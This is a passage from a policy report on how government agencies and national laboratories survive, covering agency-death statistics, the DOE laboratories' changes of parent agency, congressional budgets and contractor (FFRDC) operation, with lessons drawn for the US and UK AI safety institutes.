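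They used budget speeches to place governments on a left–right scale, and measured each government's distance from the one that had founded a given body. A typical increase in that distance multiplied the yearly risk by 1.001. The margin of error runs from about 11 per cent lower to about 12 per cent higher, which rules out a large effect of distance in this period. However, the scale does not capture every disagreement between parties, and the governing party changed only once, in 1997.

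Greasley and Hanretty suggest that British governments may not build agencies against their opponents, or may spare each other's agencies for fear of retaliation. Agencies may also follow each new government closely enough to be safe. In that case, an agency could survive by giving up part of its mission, and the data would show only that it survived.

The purpose and form of a body mattered more. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of closure faced by bodies that represent consumers or other groups. Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments had a little over half the risk faced by advisory committees. Bodies founded to supply expertise, the category nearest to a technical institution, had about a quarter less risk than bodies that represent groups, but this difference was not statistically significant. Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, except when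 public debt was high.

O'Leary (2015) examined the coalition government's plan of October 2010 to reduce the number of public bodies. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger, and political turnover again had no significant effect. Some of these planned closures and mergers might never have happened.

Turnover does seem to matter for executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's direction. Greasley and Hanretty left these agencies out. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) studied their survival from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that met official targets were no less likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the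 government's budget were somewhat safer.

The British results are compatible if an agency's survival depends on changes of minister rather than changes of governing party. A party that governs for a long time can go through many ministers, and each may want to make visible changes. The UK AI institute works inside a department and depends on public money, though it is neither an arm's-length body nor an executive agency. If changes of minister affect it as they affect executive agencies, a reshuffle could be as dangerous to it as an election.

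The table puts the samples on a common scale by dividing the number of deaths by the number of agency-years.

| Sample | Years covered | Deaths | Agency-years | Deaths per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 | About 8,100 (estimated) | 0.3 |
| 426 US agencies founded from 1946 | 1946–1997 | 251 | 6,550 | 3.8 |
| 398 of the same agencies, without the temporary ones | 1946–1997 | 227 | 6,299 | 3.6 |
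| 63 New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 47 | 1,854 | 2.5 |
| 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4 |

The British rate is about twice the American one for agencies founded since 1946. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the British researchers included small advisory committees and counted more kinds of event as a death.

### Competing definitions of death

Agencies seldom disappear completely, so researchers have to decide how much an agency must change before it counts as dead. Lewis required either complete elimination or a change of name, location and function together. A new name alone did not count, and neither did moving the whole agency to another department. Carpenter and Lewis required changes in name, functions, personnel and organisation, as well as an entry in the government's list of abolished agencies. In doubtful cases, Boin and colleagues looked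 for a new name, organisation chart and leadership, and they counted any merger or split as a death.

Researchers disagree about whether the National Archives became a new agency in 1949, when it joined the General Services Administration under a slightly different name and with additional duties. Lewis treated it as new, but Boin and colleagues did not, since the same person still led the same staff in the same building.

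Greasley and Hanretty were interested in reputation, and argued that a merger or renaming erases what outsiders have learned about an agency. They counted mergers, splits, absorptions and reorganisations as terminations. They did not list renaming separately, but their argument about reputation includes it.

The table applies each definition to the renamings of the two AI institutes.

| What counts as a death | US AI institute, renamed in 2025 and 2026 | UK AI institute, renamed in February 2025 |
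|---|---|---|
| The boundary around the group disappears | No death | No death |
| Name, location and function all change | No death: it stayed in NIST | No death |
| Name, functions, personnel and organisation all change | Doubtful: the name, stated duties and some staff changed | No death from the renaming alone |
| Name, organisation chart and leadership all change | Depends on how far the internal organisation changed | No death from the renaming alone |
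| Any break that makes outsiders form a new judgement | Two deaths | One death |

The US AI institute has died twice in about three years under the broad definition and not at all under the strict one. The broad definition is useful for judging whether companies and foreign governments can rely on the name they dealt with last year. The strict definition is better for judging whether the government can still test an AI model, although a group can keep its organizational boundary while losing the people who know how to do the tests.

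The definitions also don't depend only on whether an agency legally exists. Lewis counts the Office of Technology Assessment as dead from 1995, when it lost its funding, although the law that created it remains. Agencies that lose most of their capacity but stay open are harder to classify. Carpenter and Lewis left them out, partly because they considered such cases rare and partly because deep budget cuts often come before a formal closure.

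The federal cuts of 2025 make that decision harder to defend. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE’s Final Failure* describes how the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, tried to eliminate several small agencies in practice. At AmeriCorps, which oversees community service programmes, it put almost all the staff on leave and ordered an end to nearly half of the grants. This would not count as a death under any of the definitions above. To measure such cuts, researchers would need yearly figures for staff, spending and output in addition to agencies' opening and closing dates.

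### Missing laboratories and chosen designs

The American data leave out most of the institutions this report covers. Lewis excluded educational and research institutions, citing the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as an example. The California Institute of Technology runs that laboratory for NASA under contract, an arrangement much like that of DOE's contractor-operated laboratories. Lewis also excluded offices too small to have an entry in the Government Manual, which can rule out units inside agencies, such as the US AI institute. The British data on arm's-length bodies include some scientific ones, such as the Medical Research Council, but not units within departments.

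The missing laboratories might have had a lower death rate than the agencies in the data, because a reactor or an accelerator is expensive to close and difficult to move, or a higher one, because laboratories rarely perform duties required by law. The agency data cannot show which is true. A comparable study of laboratories would have to start with every federal laboratory founded since the 1940s, including those that closed or merged, because starting with DOE's present 17 would repeat Kaufman's mistake.

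Politicians do not assign legal forms at random, which further weakens the comparisons between them. Support for an agency may help it both to get a statute and to last, but the American studies do not measure that support. Carpenter and Lewis note that measuring interest-group support over time would require data for more than 6,500 agency-years.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because founders may take the most trouble to protect agencies they expect their opponents to attack. Protection would then look less effective than it is. The halved risk for agencies created by statute is a reasonable first estimate of how the two groups differ, but giving a particular agency a statute could have a larger or smaller effect.

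## The national laboratories' record: law, budgets and changes of parent agency

The national laboratories, which the studies of agency lifetimes mostly leave out, have outlasted three parent organisations. Los Alamos and the forerunners of several others began under the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. They passed to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1947, to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) in 1975 and to DOE in 1977. Historical documents, statutes and budget tables show what the laboratories kept at each change and who made the decisions, but they cannot show what would have happened under different laws. Nearly all of these sources concern laboratories that survived.

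### Los Alamos after the war

Los Alamos opened in 1943 to build the atomic bomb, and when the war ended it had no other mission. *The Postwar Laboratory* (Meade, 2016) describes a struggle to keep it running from September 1945 until January 1947, while its future depended on a law that Congress had yet to pass. The rest of the Manhattan Project, with sites in thirteen states, faced the same uncertainty. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016), employment fell steeply and many officials expected the plants to close.

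The army tried to reassure the staff. On 18 September 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told division leaders at Los Alamos that the laboratory would continue as a centre for weapons research, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Tennessee. He also announced that the physicist Norris Bradbury would be interim director in place of J. Robert Oppenheimer. But the administration was planning to hand the whole project to a new federal agency, and Groves could not make promises on its behalf. Bradbury thought he might be the laboratory's last director, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

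Many of the technical staff were young soldiers whom the army had drafted out of college, and they wanted to finish their degrees. Many of them left, and Bradbury wrote to Groves several times in 1946 about the losses, as Y-12 National Security Complex's *Nuclear testing continues* recounts. In May he announced that from September the laboratory would no longer pay for departing employees' travel home. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* credits this deadline with ending the exodus, because undecided employees made up their minds. Groves had also approved the first permanent housing that spring, a sign that the army expected people to stay.

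Bradbury then asked a small group of the laboratory's leaders to propose a policy. In a paper that Meade reprints, they valued the government's investment at about $75 million and argued that the country should not discard it lightly or continue all of it without review. They wanted to keep research on subjects such as nuclear physics, shock waves, plutonium chemistry and the health effects of radiation. They wanted to stop making detonators, stockpiling parts and running routine tests, because urgent jobs would always take people and machine tools away from long-term research. They also asked to be judged over ten years instead of six months. Sandia later took over much of the routine engineering, but Los Alamos went on designing and testing particular weapons.

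The AI institutes are now about as old as Los Alamos was then, and the US institute likewise depends on an executive decision and on specialists whom other employers want. However, Los Alamos had equipment and experience that no other laboratory could match, and the government needed both to keep making atomic weapons. AI companies can test their own models, so a government may find it easier to do without a public testing institute.

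### Three changes of parent

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the civilian AEC took over the Manhattan Project's property at the start of 1947. The act required the commission to support research but did not name any laboratory. Argonne had received its charter a month before the act became law. The early laboratories therefore began much as the US AI institute did, by executive decision, and Congress then gave them a parent agency established by law.

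By the 1970s critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). President Carter wanted a single energy department, and the Department of Energy absorbed ERDA less than three years after ERDA opened.

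| Parent | Period | Legal basis | What changed for the laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | To the end of 1946 | Wartime executive powers | Los Alamos and other wartime sites opened |
| AEC | 1947–1975 | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | They gained a civilian parent with a statutory duty to support research |
| ERDA | 1975–1977 | Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 | They joined an agency that covered all forms of energy |
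| DOE | Since 1977 | Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 | Their parent became a cabinet department |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, within DOE | Since 2000 | National Nuclear Security Administration Act of 1999 | The three weapons laboratories came under separate management |

The laboratories kept their sites, equipment, staff and most research programmes through the changes of 1975 and 1977. The laws that made these changes both included savings provisions, which keep existing contracts and orders in force until someone with authority changes them. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the army, the AEC, ERDA and DOE in turn, so most of the laboratory's staff kept the same employer.

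Most researchers who study agency deaths would count both the AEC and ERDA as dead, yet their laboratories carried on. In 1977 Congress also abolished its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the laboratories' main overseer since 1946. The laboratories survived without a permanent parent agency or committee because each new law transferred them along with their work, which the government still wanted.

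The 1974 act required ERDA and the Defense Department to study whether to transfer the weapons programme to the military, but it remained under civilian control. ERDA also took over coal research from the Interior Department and solar research from the National Science Foundation, so scientists at laboratories that had worked mainly on nuclear energy could now look for other kinds of work within the same agency.

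### What the statutes name

Two statutes list laboratories by name. The act that created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) defines Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia as national security laboratories, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 lists all 17 of DOE's national laboratories. These lists establish which institutions other provisions apply to, but they do not require DOE to keep a laboratory open or guarantee it any money.

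Congress has been more specific about programmes. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* cites the laws behind the Office of Science's work, including one that allows DOE to sell isotopes for less than they cost to produce. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress normally authorizes spending on the weapons programme every year in the defence bill. A secretary who wanted to end such a programme would have to deal with Congress, but could often move the work from one laboratory to another without a change in the law.

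### Proposed cuts and what Congress provided

If Congress protects the laboratories through their budgets, the effect should be clearest in years when a president proposes large cuts. The table covers two parts of DOE that the Trump administrations tried to shrink. The Office of Science funds research and large facilities at the laboratories, as well as university research. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky energy technologies, mostly outside the laboratories, so its budget is better evidence of how Congress treats a contested programme than of what the laboratories receive.

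The figures are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Most come from the Congressional Research Service. The FY2018 request for Science is from the Department of Energy's *FY 2018 SC Congressional Overview*. The FY2026 request is an estimate based on a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who put the final sum about $1.3 billion above the request.

| Fiscal year | Science: year before | Science: request | Science: Congress | ARPA-E: year before | ARPA-E: request | ARPA-E: Congress |
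|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,391 | 4,473 | 6,260 | 305 | Closure | 353 |
| 2019 | 6,260 | 5,391 | 6,585 | 353 | 0 | 366 |
| 2020 | 6,585 | 5,546 | 7,000 | 366 | 0, and the return of 287 | 425 |
| 2026 | 8,240 | About 7,100 | 8,250 | 460 | 200 | 350 |
| 2027 | 8,250 | 7,139 | 8,525 (House committee only) | 350 | 200 | 300 (House committee only) |

The administration proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by 13 to 17 per cent each time, but Congress increased it in all four completed years. For FY2018, the administration proposed a 17 per cent cut and Congress enacted a 16 per cent increase, which Ambrose (2018) described as the office's largest one-year rise since 2009. Republicans then held the White House and both chambers, so the administration and Congress disagreed about funding basic research even though the same party controlled both.

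ARPA-E came closer to closing. In 2017 House appropriators accepted the administration's proposal to end it, but Senate appropriators refused, and the final agreement gave the agency its highest annual budget to that point. The next year Representative Paul Gosar, a Republican, proposed an amendment to remove its funding. Mike Simpson, the Republican in charge of the House's energy spending bill, opposed the amendment and said it was not lawmakers' job to be "lemmings for the administration", according to AIP. The House rejected it 295 to 123. When the administration proposed closing ARPA-E for a fourth time, in FY2021, Congress provided $427 million.

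A programme can lose its funding when one chamber refuses to agree, but in 2017 the Senate's refusal saved ARPA-E, because the House needed the Senate's consent to the whole energy and water bill. Congress can also limit a president who wants to spend more. AIP reported that Congress largely rejected President Obama's FY2017 request for very large increases for renewable energy and ARPA-E, and gave ARPA-E a 5.2 per cent rise. Both episodes suggest that Congress tends to stay near the previous year's level, whether the president wants to spend more or less.

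Congress has protected these budgets less fully since 2025. ARPA-E's budget fell 24 per cent in FY2026, and the House committee's FY2027 figure would cut it by another 14 per cent. The Office of Science has received almost the same sum each year since FY2024, so inflation has reduced what it can buy. Some summaries give its FY2026 funding as $8.4 billion instead of $8.25 billion because they include repurposed infrastructure money, as Taxpayers for Common Sense explains.

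Congress can also protect a budget total while the research within it changes. For FY2027 the administration proposed to cut the Office of Science's biological and environmental research by 54 per cent and to close a facility that measures the atmosphere. The House committee restored most of the money, but its $370 million for earth and environmental science is still about 14 per cent below the FY2026 level.

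Renewable energy had the least protection. For FY2020 the administration requested $343 million for DOE's energy efficiency and renewable energy account, and Congress provided $2.79 billion. For FY2026 Congress itself cut the account from $3.46 billion to $1.95 billion, or 44 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a transfer of $1.15 billion in unspent infrastructure money raised the total to $3.1 billion, reducing that year's cut to about 10 per cent. For FY2027 the House committee accepted the administration's request for no funding for wind, solar and hydrogen research, which had received $480 million the year before.

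Congress's defence of the laboratories therefore depends on whether its majority still wants their work. Congressional support has lasted for basic science but weakened for renewable energy, although both are in the same annual bill and backed by statute.

### New missions after the Cold War

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Weapons designers had relied on test explosions to check their work, so the end of testing could have left the three weapons laboratories with much less to do. But in 1993 Congress required DOE to set up a stewardship programme to maintain weapons expertise without testing. Scientists inspect ageing warheads, study materials under extreme pressure and use computer models to predict whether a weapon would still work.

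The models needed far more powerful computers than the laboratories had, so in 1995 DOE began a programme to develop such computers for simulating weapons as a replacement for nuclear tests. Scientists at the civilian laboratories also built large computers and used them to study subjects such as climate and materials. The weapons programme strengthened supercomputing, which now has many other users.

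The laboratories began moving into genomics before the Cold War ended. Their biologists had studied radiation damage since the 1940s, and in 1946 the leaders of Los Alamos had listed health and biology among the subjects to keep. Detecting inherited mutations requires detailed knowledge of normal DNA, which gave DOE a reason to begin its own human genome programme in the 1980s. By 1997, when DOE combined the genome work of Berkeley, Livermore and Los Alamos in a Joint Genome Institute, the research had uses well beyond radiation safety.

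In November 2025 President Trump gave the laboratories another task, the Genesis Mission, under which DOE is to combine supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in one research platform. It had no defined budget at launch, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion from several agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation. NIST joined in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

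Congress has been slower to accept Genesis than the laboratories' older work. House appropriators left the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which oversees Genesis, unfunded without mentioning it. Accounts differ over the source of the requested $1.2 billion. The House Science Committee describes it as money moved from the Office of Science, while the Congressional Research Service says it would have come from unspent infrastructure funds. Including that money, the FY2027 request for the Office of Science and the new office totaled $8.34 billion, slightly more than the Office of Science received in FY2026. The administration was therefore trying to redirect research more than reduce it, although leftover infrastructure money would not provide a lasting budget.

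### Adaptation or law

All 17 laboratories are under the same statutory department and appear in the 2005 list, but funding has risen for some kinds of work and fallen for others. Between FY2019 and FY2026, appropriations rose by 84 per cent for nuclear weapons activities and 25 per cent for Science, but fell by 18 per cent for energy efficiency and renewable energy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The laboratories' shared law cannot explain these differences. Demand for the work explains them better, and a laboratory can adapt by moving towards work that is in demand.

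Law and adaptation also depend on each other. A laboratory can take a decade to build expertise in a subject such as genomics, and scientists are more likely to start if they expect their employer and its sponsor to still exist when they finish. A parent agency established by statute helps give them that confidence. Stewardship was a legal requirement as well as an adaptation by the weapons laboratories, so it supports both explanations.

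It is also hard to credit adaptation for a laboratory's survival, because almost any laboratory that has lasted eighty years will have changed its research as the science changed. To show that adaptation helped, researchers would need to show that laboratories that closed had adapted less. Some of those may have tried just as hard to adapt but found no sponsor.

### The laboratory that lost its name

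The National Laboratory of the Rockies, called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until December 2025, is a test of both explanations. Its origin in law is more specific than that of most laboratories. In 1974 Congress passed a law establishing a Solar Energy Research Institute, which opened in Colorado in 1977 and became a national laboratory in 1991. The 2005 list includes it under its old name, although DOE uses the new one in its communications.

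Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary, explained the renaming by saying DOE was "no longer picking and choosing energy sources". Inside Climate News' *‘Renewable’ No More* called it an identity shift for a leading centre of wind and solar research. By April 2026 the National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) described its purpose as advancing America's energy systems and technologies, which could cover almost any source of power.

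The laboratory's mission has become wider, as DOE said, only if enough of its earlier research continues. If Congress agrees to give wind and solar research no money in FY2027, the laboratory could lose much of the work it was best known for, even as it takes on new subjects.

The laboratory lost staff both before and after its name changed. It laid off 114 people in May 2025, citing stop-work orders from federal agencies, new directives and budget shifts, according to pv magazine's *U.S. National Renewable Energy Lab announces layoffs*. Congress had kept that year's renewable energy account at the previous year's level of $3.46 billion. The stable appropriation did not protect these jobs, because the executive still controlled which work went ahead.

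In February 2026 the laboratory cut another 134 jobs. Its spokesperson cited existing and projected funding and alignment with DOE's priorities (The Colorado Sun, 2026). In *Layoffs hit National Laboratory of the Rockies*, Taylor and McKenzie linked the losses to the 10 per cent cut in the renewable energy account. The Spokesman-Review gives the laboratory's staff as nearly 4,000, including postdoctoral researchers and interns, so the two rounds removed about 6 per cent. These cuts were serious but fell far short of closure. Colorado's members of Congress protested but did not prevent them.

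The laboratory adapted at least its stated mission but still lost staff. Ten weeks is too short to judge whether a new mission will bring in new sponsors.

### Weapons, equipment and missing laboratories

Nuclear weapons could also explain part of the laboratories' long record, but only part. Every president since Truman has kept a nuclear arsenal, and few organisations can design or maintain one. But laboratories with no weapons programme, such as the particle physics centre Fermilab, have also lasted for decades. These civilian laboratories may still benefit indirectly, because more than half of their parent agency's budget ($25.4 billion of DOE's $49.1 billion in FY2026) goes to the NNSA, whose work hardly anyone in Congress wants to stop.

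Large facilities also make a laboratory hard to close, since no company is likely to replace an accelerator. A nuclear site still requires spending on cleanup after it closes. DOE received $8.56 billion in FY2026 to clean up former weapons and research sites, and closing another would probably add to that cost. An institute whose main assets are its staff and rented computers lacks these protections.

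However, a laboratory does not necessarily depend on one machine. Brookhaven, on Long Island, closed its main collider early in 2026. MacGowan (2026), in *Brookhaven National Laboratory lays off about 20 workers*, reported that about 2,950 people still worked there after job cuts partly due to the closure. Brookhaven already had plans for a successor, an electron–ion collider that will reuse part of the old machine. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a laboratory that loses its main facility and has no replacement planned.

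The biggest weakness in the record is survivorship bias, which also affects Kaufman's count of agencies. Suppose a government founded 38 laboratories at once, and each had a 1 per cent chance of closing every year. After eighty years, about 17 (38 × 0.99^80) would remain. Someone who studied only those 17 would find no closures and might credit their survival to good design, even though it was due to luck.

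Other wartime laboratories closed. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar, employed nearly 4,000 people at its peak and lost its wartime purpose in the same month as Los Alamos. It shut at the end of 1945, although the university kept some of its people and equipment in a new research laboratory. Companies and military laboratories could continue the radar work, but the government could not easily find Los Alamos's experience with atomic weapons elsewhere.

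## Contractor operation and FFRDC status: do they protect a laboratory?

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Radiation Laboratory under a government contract, much as the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Radiation Laboratory closed and Los Alamos survived, so an outside operator does not guarantee survival, though it might improve a laboratory's chances. Supporters of the arrangement argue that it attracts scientists whom the civil service could not hire and protects them from cuts to the federal workforce. Regulations and contracts show who has the power to change a laboratory, and the staff cuts of 2025 show some of that power being used. But only one of DOE's 17 laboratories has a federal workforce, and it also differs from the others in subject and duties, so comparing them can at most suggest that contractor operation has an effect.

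### The sponsoring agreement

Section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, covers FFRDCs. (A 2025 overhaul renumbers these rules from 35.401 onwards, as a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows.) Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), an agency that wants to sponsor such a centre must first make sure that no existing organisation can effectively meet the need, and must publish notices of its plan. The same conditions apply if the sponsor later wants to change the centre's basic purpose. This gives some protection against a sudden change of that kind, although the sponsor itself judges whether the conditions are met.

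The sponsor and the operator sign an agreement that states the centre's purpose and lasts no more than five years. The sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time, but must review the centre first. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the reviewers to consider other ways of meeting the need and to assess how well the centre has kept its objectivity, independence and expertise. They also check whether its management controls costs. If a sponsor no longer needs a centre, another agency can take over the sponsorship, as SamSearch's *FAR 35.017-5* (2026) explains. Otherwise the sponsor winds the centre down.

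If every agreement ran for exactly five years, four out of five would come up for renewal during any four-year presidential term. A new administration therefore often gets an early chance to end or rewrite an agreement, but sponsors usually renew. According to Gallo, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, and the RAND Corporation has run the air force's study centre since 1946.

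DOE adds its own terms through management and operating contracts. The operator hires and pays the staff, and DOE reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee. DOE must approve the laboratory's director and other senior managers, and it keeps a field office at each laboratory to supervise daily operations. DOE can stop a project, pay for different work, decline to extend the contract or terminate it for the government's convenience.

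The government generally owns the buildings, so it also decides when to replace them. Gallo cites a 2024 government report that put the average age of DOE's laboratory facilities at 46 years and found nearly 40 per cent of them substandard or inadequate.

Congress can restrict the centres too. Every year since 1993 it has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs, and it limits the staff time the department can buy from its existing ones. Defence officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centres' work was well above the limit. Federal laboratories do not face this kind of limit.

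### What happened to the staff at Los Alamos

Los Alamos has changed operators twice, both times after safety or security failures. In 2000 two of its hard drives went missing. In 2004 the laboratory closed for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. DOE had already decided to open the contract to competition, and in June 2006 a company owned by the University of California, Bechtel and other engineering firms took over.

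Most staff kept their jobs but were no longer university employees. Members of the university's pension scheme could choose a similar pension from the new company or a savings plan, while new recruits got only the savings plan. After further safety problems, DOE held another competition, and in 2018 a partnership called Triad National Security replaced the company. Triad had to offer jobs to nearly everyone below the top managers. The University of California was a partner in Triad as well, and journalists questioned how much would change.

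The separate contract gave DOE a way to punish bad management while keeping the laboratory open. A laboratory that the government runs itself has no outside operator to dismiss, so when it fails badly, critics may turn on the institution. But DOE also generally holds a competition for the contract when it wants to change a laboratory's focus or mission.

### Why an outside employer might help

A president can freeze federal hiring, order agencies to abolish posts and reclassify some federal employees so that they are easier to dismiss. The second Trump administration did the first two in 2025 and began work on the third. None of these orders applies directly to a contractor's employees. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that operates several FFRDCs and so has an interest in defending them, says the model arose because agencies needed a critical mass of expertise that ordinary government employment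 could not supply.

Operators have their own reasons to defend a laboratory, because the contract brings them a fee, prestige and access to equipment that few universities could afford. An operator is also a separate organisation, so it can sue its sponsor, which a government-run laboratory cannot do.

In return, most of the staff give up a career federal employee's rights to notice and appeal. At the laboratory now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, the people laid off in May 2025 left the same day, according to E&E News' *National Renewable Energy Laboratory slashes 114 jobs*.

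### Federal and contractor staff in 2025

The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the one with a federal workforce, has sites in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon. It grew out of research by the Bureau of Mines, which Congress created in 1910, so its history is longer than any contractor-operated laboratory's. Federal staffing has evidently not prevented it from lasting, or from shifting its research from mine explosions to acid rain, shale gas and carbon storage.

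The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2025) reported that about 1,400 people worked at the laboratory in early 2025, including a few hundred contractors. DOE dismissed about 55 of them by email in the middle of the night on 14 February. All were on probation, a trial period of one to three years in which federal employees have few of the usual protections. A few dozen more accepted an offer to resign and be paid for several months. The laboratory also had to temporarily stop submitting research for publication. In March a judge ordered DOE and five other departments to reinstate the people they had dismissed, but the Supreme Court suspended the order in April.

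One of those dismissed had worked at the laboratory for years as a contractor and joined the federal staff only the year before so that he could lead a project. Another, Alexander Dudchenko, was developing software for extracting rare earth minerals, which the administration had declared an emergency priority, when DOE dismissed him. Within a month he had accepted a job at SLAC, a contractor-operated DOE laboratory in California where he had worked before.

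DOE's offices lost many more people. According to Energy Communities Alliance's *Change Is Coming*, a union leader put the February dismissals at 2,000. The dismissals affected between 300 and 400 people at the nuclear security agency, though DOE soon reversed most of those. Latitude Media's *The end of DOE as we know it*, citing a draft document, reported that more than 1,200 DOE employees had taken the resignation offer by mid-March. The table compares losses over longer periods, with figures for whole agencies from APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026).

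| Body | Employer | Reported loss | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE | Federal government | 17% | About a year from January 2025 |
| NASA | Federal government | 12% | About a year from January 2025 |
| NIST | Federal government | 15% | About a year from January 2025 |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Mostly federal government | About 55 dismissals (4%) and a few dozen resignations | February and March 2025 only |
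| National Laboratory of the Rockies | Contractor | 248 layoffs (6–7%) | May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Contractor | About 550 layoffs (about a tenth) | October 2025 |

The contractor figures cover announced layoffs but not resignations, so the losses are not strictly comparable. They do suggest that federal and contractor employment expose a laboratory to different risks. The federal cuts were aimed at the whole government and hit people doing work the administration wanted. The contractor-run laboratory in Colorado lost staff because the government stopped funding some of its research subjects. Los Alamos, also contractor-run, was slated for a funding increase in a proposal from the same period.

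The federal cuts also affected contractors indirectly. A laboratory that keeps all its scientists can still wait months for an official to approve their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* reports that DOE's losses were especially heavy among staff who make and manage awards, and that many energy programmes stopped in 2025. Activity began to recover in 2026. Latitude Media also reported that a DOE stop-work order put some contract workers on unpaid leave.

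### The plan to break up the atmospheric research center

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), in Boulder, Colorado, is an FFRDC that studies weather, climate and the atmosphere for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 universities and colleges, has run it since 1960. NSF had renewed UCAR's agreement through 2028, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), a campaign group that opposes breaking up NCAR.

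In November 2025 the White House budget office began considering how to split up the center. Its director, Russell Vought, announced the plan on social media on 16 December without first telling the center or UCAR. Ambrose reported that a draft memo proposed shifting the center's research from climate to weather. The plan also included closing the center's headquarters, the Mesa Laboratory, according to Eos' *Trump Administration Plans to Break Up NCAR*.

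NSF asked for ideas by 13 March 2026, but on 12 February it told the center that it had decided to transfer the center's supercomputing facility in Wyoming to another operator. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026), when the center's leaders asked an NSF official for the reason, he replied, "Because NSF has said so." UCAR holds legal title to the facility, but its agreements allow NSF to order a transfer, so ownership gave it little protection.

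UCAR sued, and on 1 June Judge R. Brooke Jackson blocked the transfer while the case continues. He thought the decision was probably unlawful because NSF gave no reason for it and ignored its own consultation, and that it might have been a response to the president's dispute with Colorado's governor over a jailed election official (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). The order left the rest of the break-up undecided. In August the Environmental Defense Fund also sued, arguing that the administration has no authority to close the center (Clark, 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). In September, Booth (2026) reported a claim that new evidence pointed to political reprisal (*New evidence shows Boulder climate lab was dismantled*).

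All of UCAR's claims rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. FFRDC status did not stop NSF, but having an operator with the money and legal standing to sue helped. Even so, by the time of the ruling, eight people had left the laboratory that works with the supercomputer and 16 had left other parts of UCAR. Four of the eight cited uncertainty about its future. About 60 people run the supercomputing center full time, and the work requires months or years of training.

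### Job losses and lost status elsewhere

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds robotic spacecraft, shows that a contractor-operated laboratory can shrink quickly without any attempt to close it. Much of its recent work depended on a plan to bring rock samples back from Mars. When Congress and NASA objected to the rising cost, the laboratory laid off about 530 employees in February 2024 and 325 that November. It laid off about 550 more in October 2025. The three rounds removed more than a fifth of its staff in under two years. The first two came under President Biden, so the change of administration was not the main cause. The first round came before that year's budget was final, because NASA had told the laboratory to plan for the lowest figure under discussion in Congress.

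The government can also withdraw FFRDC status. The official list had more than 70 centres in 1969. By fiscal year 2002 it had 36, according to the *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, and by February 2026 it had 41. These are net figures that combine additions with closures and mergers, so they cannot be used to calculate the rate at which centres left the list, but the fall after 1969 shows that the status is not permanent.

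Laboratories can survive losing FFRDC status. The Logistics Management Institute, a defence research body in Virginia, lost it in 1998 and still exists as a consultancy. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University gave it up in the late 1970s and is now much larger. It belongs to a separate group of 15 university-affiliated centres, which have long-term ties to the Defense Department but more freedom to compete for other work. But the Arecibo radio observatory in Puerto Rico lost the status in 2011, its telescope collapsed in 2020, and NSF decided not to rebuild it. Failing cables caused the collapse, so the change of status is unlikely to fully explain the outcome.

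### Accountability and cost

A laboratory that is harder for a president to control may also be harder for anyone else to control. In 1992 a Senate subcommittee concluded that weak auditing had contributed to the waste or misuse of millions of dollars at FFRDCs. GAO has listed DOE's contract management as at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s, but in 2009 it narrowed the listing to large contracts and projects in nuclear security and cleanup.

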